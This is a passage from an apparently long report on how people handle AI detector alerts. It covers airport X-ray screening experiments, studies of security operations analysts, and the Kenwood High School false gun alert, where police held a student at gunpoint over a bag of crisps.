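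Withholding the software's result until the person has made a judgment is harder with alerts than with baggage. A screener looks at every bag, so the software can wait for the screener's answer before showing its own. But a guard looks at the north fence because the detector has raised an alert, and so already knows what it found. The software could hide the score and the explanation and ask only for a look at the fence, but if it never asks on quiet nights, the guard will know that a request means an alert. Adding requests at random times would disguise the real ones, but it would also interrupt the guard more often.

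Explanations on request take less time, because people who don't want one can skip it. In the baggage experiment, however, when the AI was wrong, the odds of opening a bag were 1.7 times as high among participants who had to ask for explanations as among those who always saw one. Each opened bag added 10 seconds. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Wang and colleagues also recommend confidence scores, regular reminders of the AI's limitations and training that covers its errors, but their experiment didn't test whether any of these would reduce over-reliance.

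## Experiments that change the alarm itself

Designers can change an alarm without explaining it, by making it right more often, having it mark a place in the picture, or dividing it into grades. Researchers have tested all three changes with X-ray images of baggage, often with certified airport screeners, who are closer to the depot guard than the members of the public in the previous section. The studies used simulated detectors that relied on X-ray alone and did not explain why they had flagged a particular bag.

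The task hardly varies between experiments. A person looks at an X-ray image and has between 9 and 20 seconds to clear the bag or stop it. If the detector has flagged something, a red frame usually marks it. Researchers often score the result with *d′* ("d prime"), which measures how well someone can tell threats from harmless items and is 0 for guessing. The formula is the one used earlier for AI judges, but it uses the percentages of threats and harmless bags stopped instead of the percentages of wrong and correct answers rejected. Someone who stops 80% of the threats and 10% of the harmless bags has a *d′* of 2.1. Someone who stops 90% of the threats and 20% of the harmless bags has the same *d′*, because this person stops bags more readily but is no better at telling them apart.

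### When most alarms are false

*Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA, describes an experiment in which 122 airport screeners worked with simulated explosives detectors. The *d′* values in the table can be calculated from the other figures.

| Detector | Explosives flagged | Harmless bags flagged | *d′* of the detector | Positive predictive value | Compliance |
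|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.3 | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 1.9 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Standard, but switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 32% |

Screeners' compliance followed the share of alarms that were real, not how well the detector told explosives from harmless items. They complied much more often with the detector that had fewer false alarms than with the standard one, although the two are equally good at telling explosives from harmless items. Compliance was nearly the same for the standard and part-time detectors, even though the standard one is far better.

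Some of the explosives were complete bombs, with a detonator, a power source and wires. Screeners, who train on these, found 79% to 88% of them. Others were bare explosive material, which often looks like a harmless organic lump. With the standard detector, screeners dismissed about half of the correct alarms on bare explosives. Psychologists call this the *cry-wolf effect*, in which people start to ignore real alarms after many false ones.

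The screeners complied with 28% of alarms and missed many explosives, but the compliance rate alone would not have revealed the misses. When 30% of alarms are real, a perfect screener, who stopped every real threat and cleared every false alarm, would comply with 30% of them. The screeners came close to that rate because some of the bags they stopped were harmless. They complied more often with correct alarms than with false ones, so they weren't ignoring alarms at random. They also cleared most of the standard detector's false alarms, so they stopped about as many harmless bags with it as with the other two.

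With either of the better detectors, screeners still caught many more bare explosives than they did alone, but fewer than the detector had flagged by itself.

The effect was stronger when the threats were harder to recognise. *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) tested screeners on bombs hidden in laptops and other electronic devices, and analysed results from 98 screeners. Two groups had a detector, one viewing the devices in separate trays and the other viewing them inside packed bags. A third group viewed the trays without a detector. The researchers told the screeners how often the detector caught bombs and how often it raised false alarms. The screeners could not tell from these figures that only 12 of the detector's 46 alarms (26%) were real.

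| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms followed | 13% | 8% |
| Unmarked bombs missed | 60% | 82% |

Huegli and colleagues attribute the missed unmarked bombs to over-reliance on the absence of an alarm. That may be right, but bombs in packed bags are also harder to see, which could partly explain the 82%. No group looked at packed bags without a detector to test this.

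They propose sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, where staff open it or test it for traces of explosive, instead of letting the screener decide. For the group with trays, this rule would have caught about 5 more of the 12 marked bombs per screener but required about 30 more searches. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018) reports a similar result from an earlier experiment at two airports. Screeners and machine together detected more when alarms led automatically to a search than when screeners first judged them on screen, with slightly more false alarms.

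At the depot, the second camera would turn towards the trees after every alert, so the guard wouldn't have to decide whether to check. When a check takes little effort, making it automatic is probably better than explaining the alert well enough for a tired person to choose the check. Explanations matter more for decisions that can't be automatic, such as stopping the tanker.

### A frame in the wrong place

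A red frame is already a simple explanation, although it doesn't show what is suspicious about the part of the picture it marks. The heat maps in the 280-participant baggage experiment worked similarly. A frame also draws attention away from everything outside it, which matters if the real threat is elsewhere.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 screeners from one airport (the paper's highlights say 115) and analysed 99. The detector looked for explosives and correctly marked 48 of 64 bombs for everyone. It also made 32 errors, which differed between three groups:

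| Group | Frames in harmless bags | Frames around a harmless item in a bag with a gun or knife |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms only | 32 | 0 |
| Misplaced frames only | 0 | 32 |
| Both | 16 | 16 |

Screeners in the two groups with misplaced frames detected knives about 8 percentage points less often than those who had only false alarms. The effect on guns, which are easier to spot, was weaker. Screeners in all three groups detected between 90% and 93% of bombs, so the errors didn't make correct frames less useful. Trust ratings were also about the same in all three groups, around 3 out of 7, so a buyer who relied on a trust questionnaire would have missed the drop in knife detection.

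The researchers suggest that a frame can lead the screener to examine the marked object, decide that it isn't explosive, and end the search without looking properly at the rest of the bag. Response times didn't differ between the groups, but this neither confirms nor rules out the idea, because time spent on the marked object could have replaced time spent elsewhere.

Half of the bags with knives had a misplaced frame in the second group and only a quarter in the third, yet the third group found no more knives. Each misplaced frame therefore does not seem to do a fixed amount of harm. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the second group could learn to keep searching, because every wrong frame meant that there was a gun or a knife somewhere else in the bag. This lesson was less dependable when some wrong frames were plain false alarms. At a real checkpoint, where hardly any bag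 contains a weapon, screeners would have almost no chance to learn it.

Eye tracking could show where screeners look after they have dealt with a frame. CASRA has run such an experiment with a system that marks guns and knives, to find out how much correct marks help, whether detection suffers when the system misses a threat, and whether screeners concentrate less when the system helps them. CASRA promises to share the results after analysing the data.

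Nobody in these experiments had to combine a picture with another kind of evidence, but a misplaced frame could lead a guard to dismiss a correct fused alert. If the depot's software draws a frame around a bird while the microphone picks up a drone behind the trees, the guard may check the frame, recognise the bird and dismiss the alert. A display could reduce this risk by adding "sound also suggests a drone" next to the frame, or by leaving the frame out when the camera contributed little to the alert.

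### False alarms that look right

Wrong frames also differ in how convincing they are. In *Some cues are more equal than others*, Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues asked 120 psychology students to look for guns and knives. When the detector raised a false alarm, some students saw a frame around an object that resembled a weapon, such as part of a suitcase's wheel mounting that looked like a gun. Others saw the same bag with a frame around an object such as a plastic box. Half the students had a detector that was correct on 72% of the images, and the rest had one that was correct on 91%.

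| Average *d′* | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames: resembling a weapon, or not | 2.14 | 2.57 |
| Detector's advice: 72% correct, or 91% | 2.23 | 2.48 |

(The paper's abstract reverses the result for plausibility.) The paper also reports how readily each group said that a threat was present. Combined with *d′*, this implies that students who saw plausible wrong frames stopped roughly 19% of the harmless bags, compared with 7% in the other group. They also found slightly more of the weapons, about 90% compared with 87%, so the plausible wrong frames did harm mainly by leading students to believe false alarms.

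This happened even though the plausible frames weren't especially plausible. In a pilot study, people rated from 0 to 1 how likely the marked objects were to be weapons. The plausible ones averaged 0.40 and the implausible ones 0.25.

As detectors improve, the remaining errors may be the ones that look most like threats, which people are least able to catch. Chavaillaz and colleagues note this as a paradox for designers. Richer explanations could create the same problem. A false alarm may be harder to reject when a heat map closely follows the outline of the depot's speck, or when a sentence describes "steady movement above the trees", than when a crude box covers half the sky.

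The experiment also tested the closest thing to an explanation in these studies. Half of the students read beforehand that the detector could mistake a harmless object for a threat because the two looked alike. This general warning didn't cover individual bags. Students who read it took longer to report a threat, an average of 1.59 seconds compared with 1.37, and were no better at detecting one. Their trust didn't change either.

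That result weakens the case for reminding people of an AI's limitations, which Wang and colleagues recommended after their experiment with the 280 participants. However, the text describing the detector's weaknesses was short and had no examples, and Chavaillaz and colleagues suggest trying interactive training with examples of wrongly marked objects. For now, spending money on the detector first seems better, because raising its share of correct advice from 72% to 91% improved detection and describing its weaknesses didn't.

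### Who gains from a cue

In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues tested 30 certified screeners and 31 students with no screening experience, one of whom they excluded. Half of each group worked without help. The other half could switch at any time between no cue, a frame around the whole bag with the word "Target", and a frame around the suspicious object.

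| Average *d′* | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Certified screeners | 2.29 | 2.33 |
| Novices | 1.15 | 1.49 |

The aid helped novices but made no clear difference to screeners. The difference between the two groups' gains fell just short of statistical significance for *d′* (p = 0.06), but the evidence for a difference was stronger for locating weapons. Novices correctly located 42% of the weapons without the aid and 57% with it, while screeners went from 74% to 78%.

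Because participants chose their own cues, the results can't show whether framing the object is better than framing the bag. Most preferred some form of cue, but three of the 15 screeners with access to the aid never switched it on. *Automation in visual inspection tasks* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2018), the researchers' previous study, did assign cue types to people. According to the team's later paper on plausible frames, people in that study detected more with a reliable system than with an unreliable one.

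Screeners followed 76% of the aid's alarms and novices 58%, though both groups reported similar trust. The screeners could recognise a gun or knife for themselves, so they had reason to agree with a correct alarm. The researchers think the screeners used the aid to confirm their own judgement, but didn't ask them whether they did.

These results fit the other experiments. CASRA's screeners could already recognise complete bombs but not bare explosives, and detectors helped them a lot with the explosives and little with the bombs. At the two airports tested in 2018, detectors helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives, but helped less experienced screeners with bombs too.

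An operator of a fused detector may be an expert in one modality and a novice in another. The depot guard can probably recognise a bird on video but has little idea what a drone looks like on a spectrogram. A mark on the spectrogram could therefore help more than a box on the video, but the guard would find it harder to check and so would be less likely to notice when it was wrong. A recording of a real drone to compare with tonight's sound might help the guard more.

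### Two grades or four

If a detector outputs 0.91 for one alert and 0.81 for another, the alarm could show the operator some of that difference. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* (Zhou, 2026) compared three ways of presenting a detector's output in a simulated subway checkpoint. A two-level alarm said "Danger" or "Safe". A four-level alarm added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for less certain cases. An automated decision hid the "Safe" bags, so participants checked only the rest. Each participant used all three with a detector that classified 70%, 80% or 90% of the bags correctly, and knew its accuracy. Forbidden items were in 30 out of 100 bags.

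The next table shows the share of bags receiving each message that contained a forbidden item, calculated from the settings in the paper. The number in brackets is how many bags out of 100 received that message.

| Alarm | Message | Detector 70% correct | Detector 90% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | Danger | 50% (42) | 79% (34) |
| | Safe | 16% (58) | 5% (66) |
| Four levels | Danger | 69% (13) | 89% (27) |
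| | Warning | 41% (29) | 43% (7) |
| | Possible safe | 20% (35) | 22% (9) |
| | Safe | 9% (23) | 2% (57) |

The four-level alarm contains all the information in the two-level one, since a person could treat "Warning" as "Danger" and "Possible safe" as "Safe". It should be most useful with the weak detector, because 64 of the 100 bags get one of the uncertain messages, compared with 16 for the strong detector.

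With the detector that was 90% correct, people did significantly worse with four alarm levels than with two. Their average *d′* was 1.87 with four levels and about 2.8 with two, compared with 2.56 for the detector alone. At 70% and 80%, the difference between the alarms was not significant. The web abstract of *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* claims that graded alarms can improve detection when a detector is less reliable. The full paper doesn't establish this, although in interviews, people with the weakest detector considered the four-level alarm the better choice.

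The result at 90% is surprising, but it comes from six graduate students and needs repeating with more people. If people made errors equally often on threats and harmless bags, a fall from 2.8 to 1.87 means about 10 more errors in 100 bags. Only 16 bags had an uncertain message, so people must have got most of those wrong or also made more errors on bags marked "Danger" or "Safe". Confusion over the two middle grades would hardly explain the fall by itself.

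The exclusions add to the doubt. Zhou analysed 18 of 21 participants but explains only one of the three exclusions, that of a man who was less accurate than the detector. Zhou reports the same outcome, accuracy below the detector's, for the four-level alarm.

Zhou did not calculate *d′* for the automated decision, because people no longer saw all the bags. At the settings used, the weak detector would hide 9 of the 30 forbidden items from them, and the strong one would hide 3. Students with the strong detector gave the automated decision the highest average trust ratings, but only one of the five ratings, perceived reliability, differed significantly between alarms.

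Here the machine cleared bags that seemed safe, whereas in the test at the two airports it sent suspicious bags to a search. Airports may soon use automated clearing more widely. In April, Bielby (2026) reported in *Smiths Detection's automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification* that a system that flags prohibited items had gained European approval for "alarm-only" screening. As the term suggests, people then review only the bags with an alarm, so even a good on-screen explanation can't help them find a threat in the other bags.

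Zhou's results are too weak to rule out graded alerts at a depot. A sensible trial would start with two grades that lead to different actions, such as "check the second camera" and "prepare to stop loading". Distinguishing between messages that lead to the same action only gives the guard more to read.

### Threats are much rarer at a real checkpoint

Researchers need enough threats in a test to measure how many threats people catch, so they make them far more common than they are in real use.

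| What varied | People | Images with a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that were real (CASRA) | 122 screeners | About 8–9% with explosives (calculated) |
| Devices in trays or bags (Huegli and colleagues) | 98 screeners | 12.5% |
| Misplaced frames (Huegli and colleagues) | 99 screeners | 24% |
| Plausibility of wrong frames (Chavaillaz and colleagues) | 120 students | 50% |
| Aid or no aid (Chavaillaz and colleagues) | 30 screeners, 30 novices | 50% |
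| Grades of alarm (Zhou) | 18 students | 30% |

At airports, threats appear in about 2% to 4% of X-ray images. Nearly all of these are tests, either pictures of weapons that software inserts into images of real bags or dummy weapons that inspectors send through the machines. Simulated explosives appear in 1% to 2% of images. At that rate, the base-rate calculation in the first section gives a positive predictive value of 4% to 8% for CASRA's standard detector and 11% to 20% for the one with fewer false alarms.

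So screeners at work would get many more false alarms for each real one than in the experiment, and might well ignore a larger share of the real ones. Huegli and colleagues also expect misplaced frames to do more harm at work, because people are worse at finding rare targets.

CASRA advises telling screeners to send every bag with an alarm to a second search if fewer than half of the alarms are real. Given the low rates in service, this would apply to all three of its detectors. According to CASRA, searching the 5% of bags flagged by the detector with fewer false alarms seems feasible without extra staff, but searching the 20% flagged by the standard one is impractical. An airport with the older equipment would have to reduce false alarms before it could follow the advice. CASRA expects newer computed tomography scanners, which build a three-dimensional image of the bag, to bring the rate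 below 5%.

The evidence also comes largely from one network of researchers. Adrian Schwaninger, CASRA's chairman, co-authored all four papers in the table by Huegli's and Chavaillaz's teams. The threats were images that experts had recorded or merged into pictures of bags, and screeners who dismissed a correct alarm faced no consequences.

The experiments used a single modality, and this limitation matters most for fused alerts. A screener can check a red frame against the same X-ray image the detector used, but a guard who receives an alert based partly on radar or radio signals may have only the video to check it against. If the video shows nothing, the guard can't tell whether the alert is false or the drone is too far away to see, and none of the experiments tested that situation.

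## What happened when alerts reached working operators

In the baggage experiments, nobody else had to act on the screeners' decisions. Two studies in security operations centres and a false alarm at a high school in Maryland show what people do with alerts at work. One centre used a classifier that examined files, the other applied rules to network and computer logs, and the school used video alone. None of these detectors was a fused model, and only the first centre had a tool that explained its alerts.

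### An explanation tool that analysts rarely opened

In *Explainable AI in Cybersecurity Operations* (Network and Distributed System Security Symposium, NDSS, 2022), Nyre-Yu, Morris and colleagues studied an explanation tool in daily use. They followed 11 analysts who took turns handling alerts at a large company. A classifier labelled PDF files and macros (small programs inside documents) as malicious, benign or uncertain. The new tool used TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, to list the ten features that most influenced the label. Red bars marked features that pointed to malware, and green bars marked features that pointed to a harmless file.

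The researchers added code that recorded what analysts opened, to measure use without interrupting them. They collected data for 36 days with an older explanation display and 43 days with the new tool. Over those 79 days the classifier triggered 2,834 alerts, about 36 a day, and analysts promoted 17 of them to "events" for closer investigation. Analysts opened the old explanation in 2 of 9 events and the new one in 2 of 8. In one of those 8 events, they never opened the program that contained the tool. All 11 analysts received a survey about trust and satisfaction, and one completed it.

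Analysts seldom used the tool, but there were too few events to establish that it was no more popular than the old one. With 2 uses in 8 events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. The published counts also leave out the 2,817 alerts that analysts didn't promote, so they don't cover most of the triage. For events in which analysts opened an explanation, the average time to close the event rose from 85 minutes to 724 because one event stayed open for almost a day.

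According to the paper's abstract, the tool did not improve the accuracy of analysts' decisions. The pilot found no evidence of a gain, but it could hardly have found any, because the tables record only whether analysts agreed with the classifier. They agreed in 15 of the 16 events where it gave a definite label, including all three in which they opened an explanation. Without an independent check of the files, that agreement could mean that both were right or that the analysts repeated the classifier's mistakes.

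Nyre-Yu and colleagues attribute the low use mainly to the fact that analysts didn't need to know how the classifier reached its label to do their job. An analyst has to decide whether a file is dangerous, and the classifier is only one of several detectors, which often disagree. Working out why one of them produced a particular label can take longer than examining the file itself. The analysts also seemed to trust the classifier already, so they had little reason to investigate its output.

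The tool was also easy to overlook. Analysts made their decisions in an incident-tracking system that displayed the classifier's label, but the explanation was in a collapsible menu in a different program. The researchers held one day of training, and some of the analysts who missed it said that was why they didn't use the tool. Analysts who opened the explanation found feature names such as "pdf text keyword view", which could mean several things to someone who hadn't built the model.

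The right fix depends on which of these reasons was decisive. Moving the tool to the main screen would help if analysts overlooked it. But if they don't need to know why the classifier chose a label, the move would only add clutter, and the screen should show the suspicious part of the file instead. The pilot can't show which reason was decisive, but follow-up interviews with three people who maintained or supported the company's models suggest that the tool's content needed work too. All three wanted it to include a figure for the classifier's confidence. Another need raised in the interviews was to see what in the file had produced each feature, which analysts had to look up by hand.

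The maintainers had more use for explanations than the analysts did, because maintainers look for wrong predictions and decide which features to add. The interviews also showed that the main maintainer trusted the analysts' decisions more than the model's, even though the analysts tended to agree with the model. If maintainers treat the analysts' decisions as correct answers for retraining, some of the model's own mistakes could enter its training data as confirmed cases.

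Analysts in the earlier interviews had asked for context and past cases, but this tool offered a ranking of features, so its low use doesn't contradict the interview findings.

### Right decisions with wrong reasons

Analysts who never open a model's explanation still have to explain their own decisions to the colleague on the next shift, a customer or an auditor. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested how well they do this in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* A search of 257 documents had found only one earlier peer-reviewed study that addressed a similar question.

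In April 2025, 12 full-time analysts at a centre in German-speaking Europe judged six cases from their own centre. The alerts came from the centre's normal rules, so the study did not test an AI model or an explanation tool. The analysts had the same data and access rights as on a working day. They had 30 minutes to decide whether each case was a true or a false alarm and to write down why, without talking to colleagues.

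| Case | Scored as | Correct decisions (of 12) | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own scanner looks for weak points in the network | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' traffic that a firewall rule allows | False alarm | 11 | 1 |
| A computer tries to contact an attacker's server | True alarm | 9 | 5 |
| Windows checks its internet connection | False alarm | 9 | 2 |
| A device on unstable Wi-Fi sends data again | False alarm | 9 | 3 |
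| Security software quarantines a malicious script | True alarm | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right, or 83%, compared with the 67% they would have scored by calling every case a false alarm. They explained 57 of the 60 correct decisions, but only 22 of those explanations (39%) gave the actual cause. (The paper reports 22, but the rows of its table add up to 23.) In 31% of the 72 decisions, the analysts were right and gave the actual cause.

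The gap was widest for the developers' traffic. Eleven analysts recognised a false alarm, but only one explained it correctly, as "developer test". Two gave no explanation and eight gave a wrong one, such as "download Ubuntu" (a free operating system). The alarm was false only because a rule explicitly allowed these developers' traffic. Somebody may well have been downloading Ubuntu, but this centre wants its analysts to investigate such downloads because they can hide an attack. An analyst who applied the Ubuntu reason to the next alert could dismiss a real intrusion.

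Three researchers scored the explanations, which took a good deal of judgement, and they agreed on 82% of the scores. One of them, who scored without inside knowledge of the centre, marked "developer test" as wrong for being too vague, but a colleague with that knowledge overruled the mark. One entry in the answer key is also uncertain. Moosmann and colleagues scored the Windows connection check as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true one, because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, nine analysts were wrong and three were right, and the share of correct decisions falls from 83% to 75%.

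Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts decided by intuition, and some participants confirmed that they went by what felt normal. The paper also mentions that analysts may have known the cause but explained it badly. They had about five minutes per case, and most said this wasn't enough. In an earlier study by Kersten and colleagues, four analysts got 36 of 40 decisions right with a median of ten minutes per alert, though they also had to think aloud. The 39% therefore measures what analysts can write down in a hurry, which is still relevant because they write their real case notes in a hurry too.

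More confident or experienced analysts did not give better explanations, though 12 people are too few to rule out a link. The paper attributes the success of three top performers to comparing several fields in the logs with the company's database of its machines. However, its table shows that two of these three explained only two cases correctly, fewer than another analyst whom it doesn't count among the best.

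Participants often complained of missing information, although nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the database. Like the analysts in the pilot, they made little use of facts they had to look for elsewhere. The scanner case was the easiest to explain because one database entry settled it. The connection check produced more than 31,000 log entries in a day, and participants were unsure which mattered.

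### Analysts' reasons as a record and as a standard

An organisation that has to account for its decisions needs to record the reasons as well as the outcomes. Suppose the depot guard correctly dismisses an alert and writes "nothing there". A month later, a drone gets through after a similar alert, and an investigator wants to know what the guards usually check. The investigator can't tell from the note whether anyone turned the second camera or listened to the sound. If the hum of the transformer caused the first alert, nobody has learned that either, and the detector will keep reporting it.

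Making guards give a reason, as some organisations do for overrides, produces a record, but Moosmann and colleagues' results suggest that much of it will be vague or wrong. The system could automatically log details such as which recordings the guard played and what the second camera showed, which would at least separate what the guard checked from what the guard concluded. Moosmann and colleagues recommend showing key facts and past cases next to the alert and holding regular exercises in which analysts explain their decisions.

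Wrong reasons also cause problems when researchers use people's reasons as the standard for a model's explanations. VLTCrisis, the system for disaster posts, learned to select evidence by training on words that annotators had marked. That can work when the evidence is in the post and the annotators have time to read it. In the developers' case, the decisive fact was a company rule that wasn't in the log entries. A model trained to imitate the 12 analysts would have learned a reason like "download Ubuntu" and scored well for agreeing with the experts. Taking the most common answer wouldn't have helped, because eight of the nine explanations for that case were wrong.

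The analysts' decisions are a much safer standard than their reasons. A developer who wants both should have someone establish the cause of each alert independently, as Moosmann and colleagues did from incident records and the database, and record that cause separately from what the analyst wrote at the time. Even that may not establish the cause in every case, as the connection check shows.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood High School

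On the evening of 20 October 2025, a 16-year-old was waiting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County after football practice. He had been eating a bag of crisps. The school system used software from Omnilert to search video from school cameras for guns, and the software flagged him.

A person at Omnilert first checked the image. According to The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*, the company's monitoring team thought it closely resembled a gun and forwarded it within seconds, with a short video and the camera's location. The next table follows the timeline that Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published eight days later.

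| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police officer who works with them review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

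Police pointed guns at the student, ordered him to the ground, handcuffed him and searched him. They found no weapon. Body-camera footage obtained by CBS News shows the search, and its article *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that officers detained all four teenagers in the group.

The superintendent said afterwards that the program "did what it was supposed to do", which was to raise an alert for people to check. That's a fair description of the first two minutes, when the detector made a mistake and the reviewers corrected it. A study that recorded only the reviewers' decisions would have counted Kenwood as a correct dismissal.

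The rules for everyone else were less clear. Principals and other staff receive alerts and cancellations, but the school system says this is only to keep them informed. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by going to the resource officer, then said that administrators should work directly with the central security office. The spokesperson got this wrong despite having time to check, so a principal looking at a possible gun could make the same mistake.

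### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported in November 2025. The Baltimore Banner gives the most detailed account of its findings. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video, and paused it to enlarge the image. On a phone, zooming in on the student's hand could make a user miss the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff, and speaking with police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

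The investigators could not confirm that administrators had received training in person before the system went live, because nobody produced attendance logs. There had been a few meetings and no individual training. They recommended three changes:

- The safety office should review how many people receive alerts.
- Staff should use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.
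- Executive staff and the police should have training on the protocols twice a year.

The school system said it would adopt the recommendations and that it had already retrained administrators and police. A few weeks after Kenwood, police searched Parkville High School in response to another Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*.

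The report also attributed the false alarm to the movement, position and angle of the student's hand, and denied that the software had mistaken a bag of crisps for a threat. Omnilert had blamed the lighting, the colours of the bag and the way he held it. The student, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of crisps. The report and Omnilert gave rival explanations of the model's output, and both are plausible. An engineer could test which is faithful by running the detector on the same frames with the bag removed and the hand left as it was.

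The inspector general found no sign of racial bias, reasoning that the software analyzes only moving objects and doesn't use race or gender. The student's grandfather was not persuaded. Software that doesn't use race can still raise more false alarms for some groups than others, for instance if it handles dark clothing or skin badly in poor light. Testing for that would require comparing false-alarm rates between groups.

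### How many of the alerts were false

According to The Baltimore Banner, the school system's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required telling the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99% of alerts being false positives. The two claims differ slightly, because an alert about a realistic toy or a police officer's own gun might not be a simple mistake, even if it didn't require a call to the police. Still, the positive predictive value can't have been much above 1%, and was probably lower.

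As at the depot, even a decent detector can produce a figure this low if real threats are rare enough. The students' lawyer has said the county gets 12 false positives a day. Across the 9,500 cameras the inspector general counted, that would be about one false alarm per camera every two years. If Omnilert's staff checked all of these alerts as they checked the one at Kenwood, the figure of less than 1% also describes the alerts that remained after a person had reviewed them.

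According to the students' lawsuit, the alert carried a confidence rating of 90%. Someone who receives one alert a year could easily read that as a 90% chance of a gun. The record of past alerts would have been a better guide for the principal. A sentence such as "fewer than 1 in 100 of these alerts have needed the police" would fit on a phone screen. But it could also make people less likely to act on an alert if one is someday real, since airport screeners complied less often with detectors whose alarms were mostly false.

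### The lawsuit's allegations

On 17 November 2026, the four students sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal, the director of school safety and police officers. No court has ruled on their claims, which include unreasonable search, false arrest and negligence. The students want damages and an order stopping the schools from using Omnilert until training and protocols improve.

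International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* summarises the complaint, which alleges that the three reviewers recognised a bag of crisps and that the system automatically sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert. The complaint says that more than ten minutes later, the principal opened the original alert, took a screenshot of the student and sent it to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police. The police dispatched officers at 7:21. In this account, at least six cars arrived and officers handcuffed and searched all four students, whereas CBS reports that they searched one.

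WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips* reports an allegation that the officers had the picture but didn't look at it before drawing their guns. It also reports that the suit says the principal overrode the cancellation, which conflicts with the inspector general's account that the principal had not noticed it. The difference matters a great deal for blame but less for the design of alerts, because in both versions a person outside the review could restart a response that the reviewers had ended.

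Omnilert apologised to the students in a statement, saying that its process had worked up to the cancellation and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Its system could not ensure this once someone had a copy of the picture on their phone.

### The picture travelled without its status

By 7:06, the alert consisted of a picture and a status. Cancelling the alert changed the status and sent a text message but left the picture unchanged. If the complaint is right about the screenshot, the principal then copied the picture alone. The resource officer and the precinct received an image that looked the same as it had at 7:04, when nobody at the school system had reviewed it.

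The alert's wording also changed before it reached the police. WMAR-2 News' *'I don't think a chip bag should be mistaken for a gun'* reprinted a letter to parents in which the principal described an alert that someone "may have been in possession of a weapon". The first officer to arrive was responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. That report left out the uncertainty and the fact that the alert had come from software with a long record of false alarms.

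An attribution map would not have fixed this. A heat map would have marked the student's hand, which the principal had already enlarged. It would also have looked the same before and after the cancellation, because it depends on the model's input and output, which the reviewers didn't change. The missing fact was that three people had looked at the picture and found no gun, and even a faithful attribution method can't show that. A red patch over the hand might have made the screenshot more alarming to the officers who received it.

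Simply marking the picture as cancelled could have helped. The principal contacted the officer 11 minutes after the cancellation. If the linked page had by then shown "cancelled 7:06, no weapon" across the middle of the picture, a screenshot would have included the notice. A label in the corner would not be enough, because people zoom in on the hand. The app that the inspector general recommended would give every recipient the same view, but it wouldn't update a copy that someone had already forwarded.

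A copy of an alert made before the cancellation won't show that it was cancelled, so somebody has to ask. A dispatcher who receives a picture from a gun detector could call the office that reviews the alerts and request the current status. A delay could be deadly if the gun is real, so the dispatcher should call while the police cars are on their way. At Kenwood, six minutes passed between the principal's report and the first officer's arrival, which was enough time to learn that the reviewers had cancelled the alert and to tell the officers by radio.

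Sending alerts to fewer people would also mean that fewer people could restart a cancelled one. But ten of the fifteen recipients at Kenwood were in the police department, and one police officer had helped cancel the alert. The department therefore had the right information before it sent anyone, but that information had not reached the officers in the cars.

### A clarinet and a missed gun

A Florida middle school went into lockdown after a different system, ZeroEyes, mistook a pupil's clarinet for a weapon. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* mentions the case alongside Kenwood. A lockdown frightens children but is much easier to reverse than a confrontation with armed officers, so it's reasonable to require less certainty before ordering one.

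The opposite error occurred in January 2025 at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. A gunman opened fire in the cafeteria, killing one student and then himself, and the system raised no alert about his gun. The company's chief executive said the weapon had not been visible to the cameras, so the software had not failed to recognise it. A student whose arm was grazed has sued Omnilert and the firm that installed the system, alleging that Omnilert knew or should have known about limitations that could cause the system to miss a gun in a real emergency.

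An explanation attached to an alert can't help when the system doesn't raise one. Staff could still benefit from knowing what the cameras can't see, so that they take a screen without alerts to mean "no gun in view" rather than "no gun". At Antioch, that knowledge might have affected where the district put cameras or what else it spent money on, but it would probably not have stopped the gunman on the day.

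These cases became public because something went badly wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often people handle alerts badly. The Maryland Center for School Safety (2025) is conducting a two-year study of weapon detection in public middle and high schools that may give a broader picture. The second part is due in December 2026. The published reports will leave out details about individual schools, however, so principals may still not learn how often alerts at their own schools are real.

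### Passing on a fused alert

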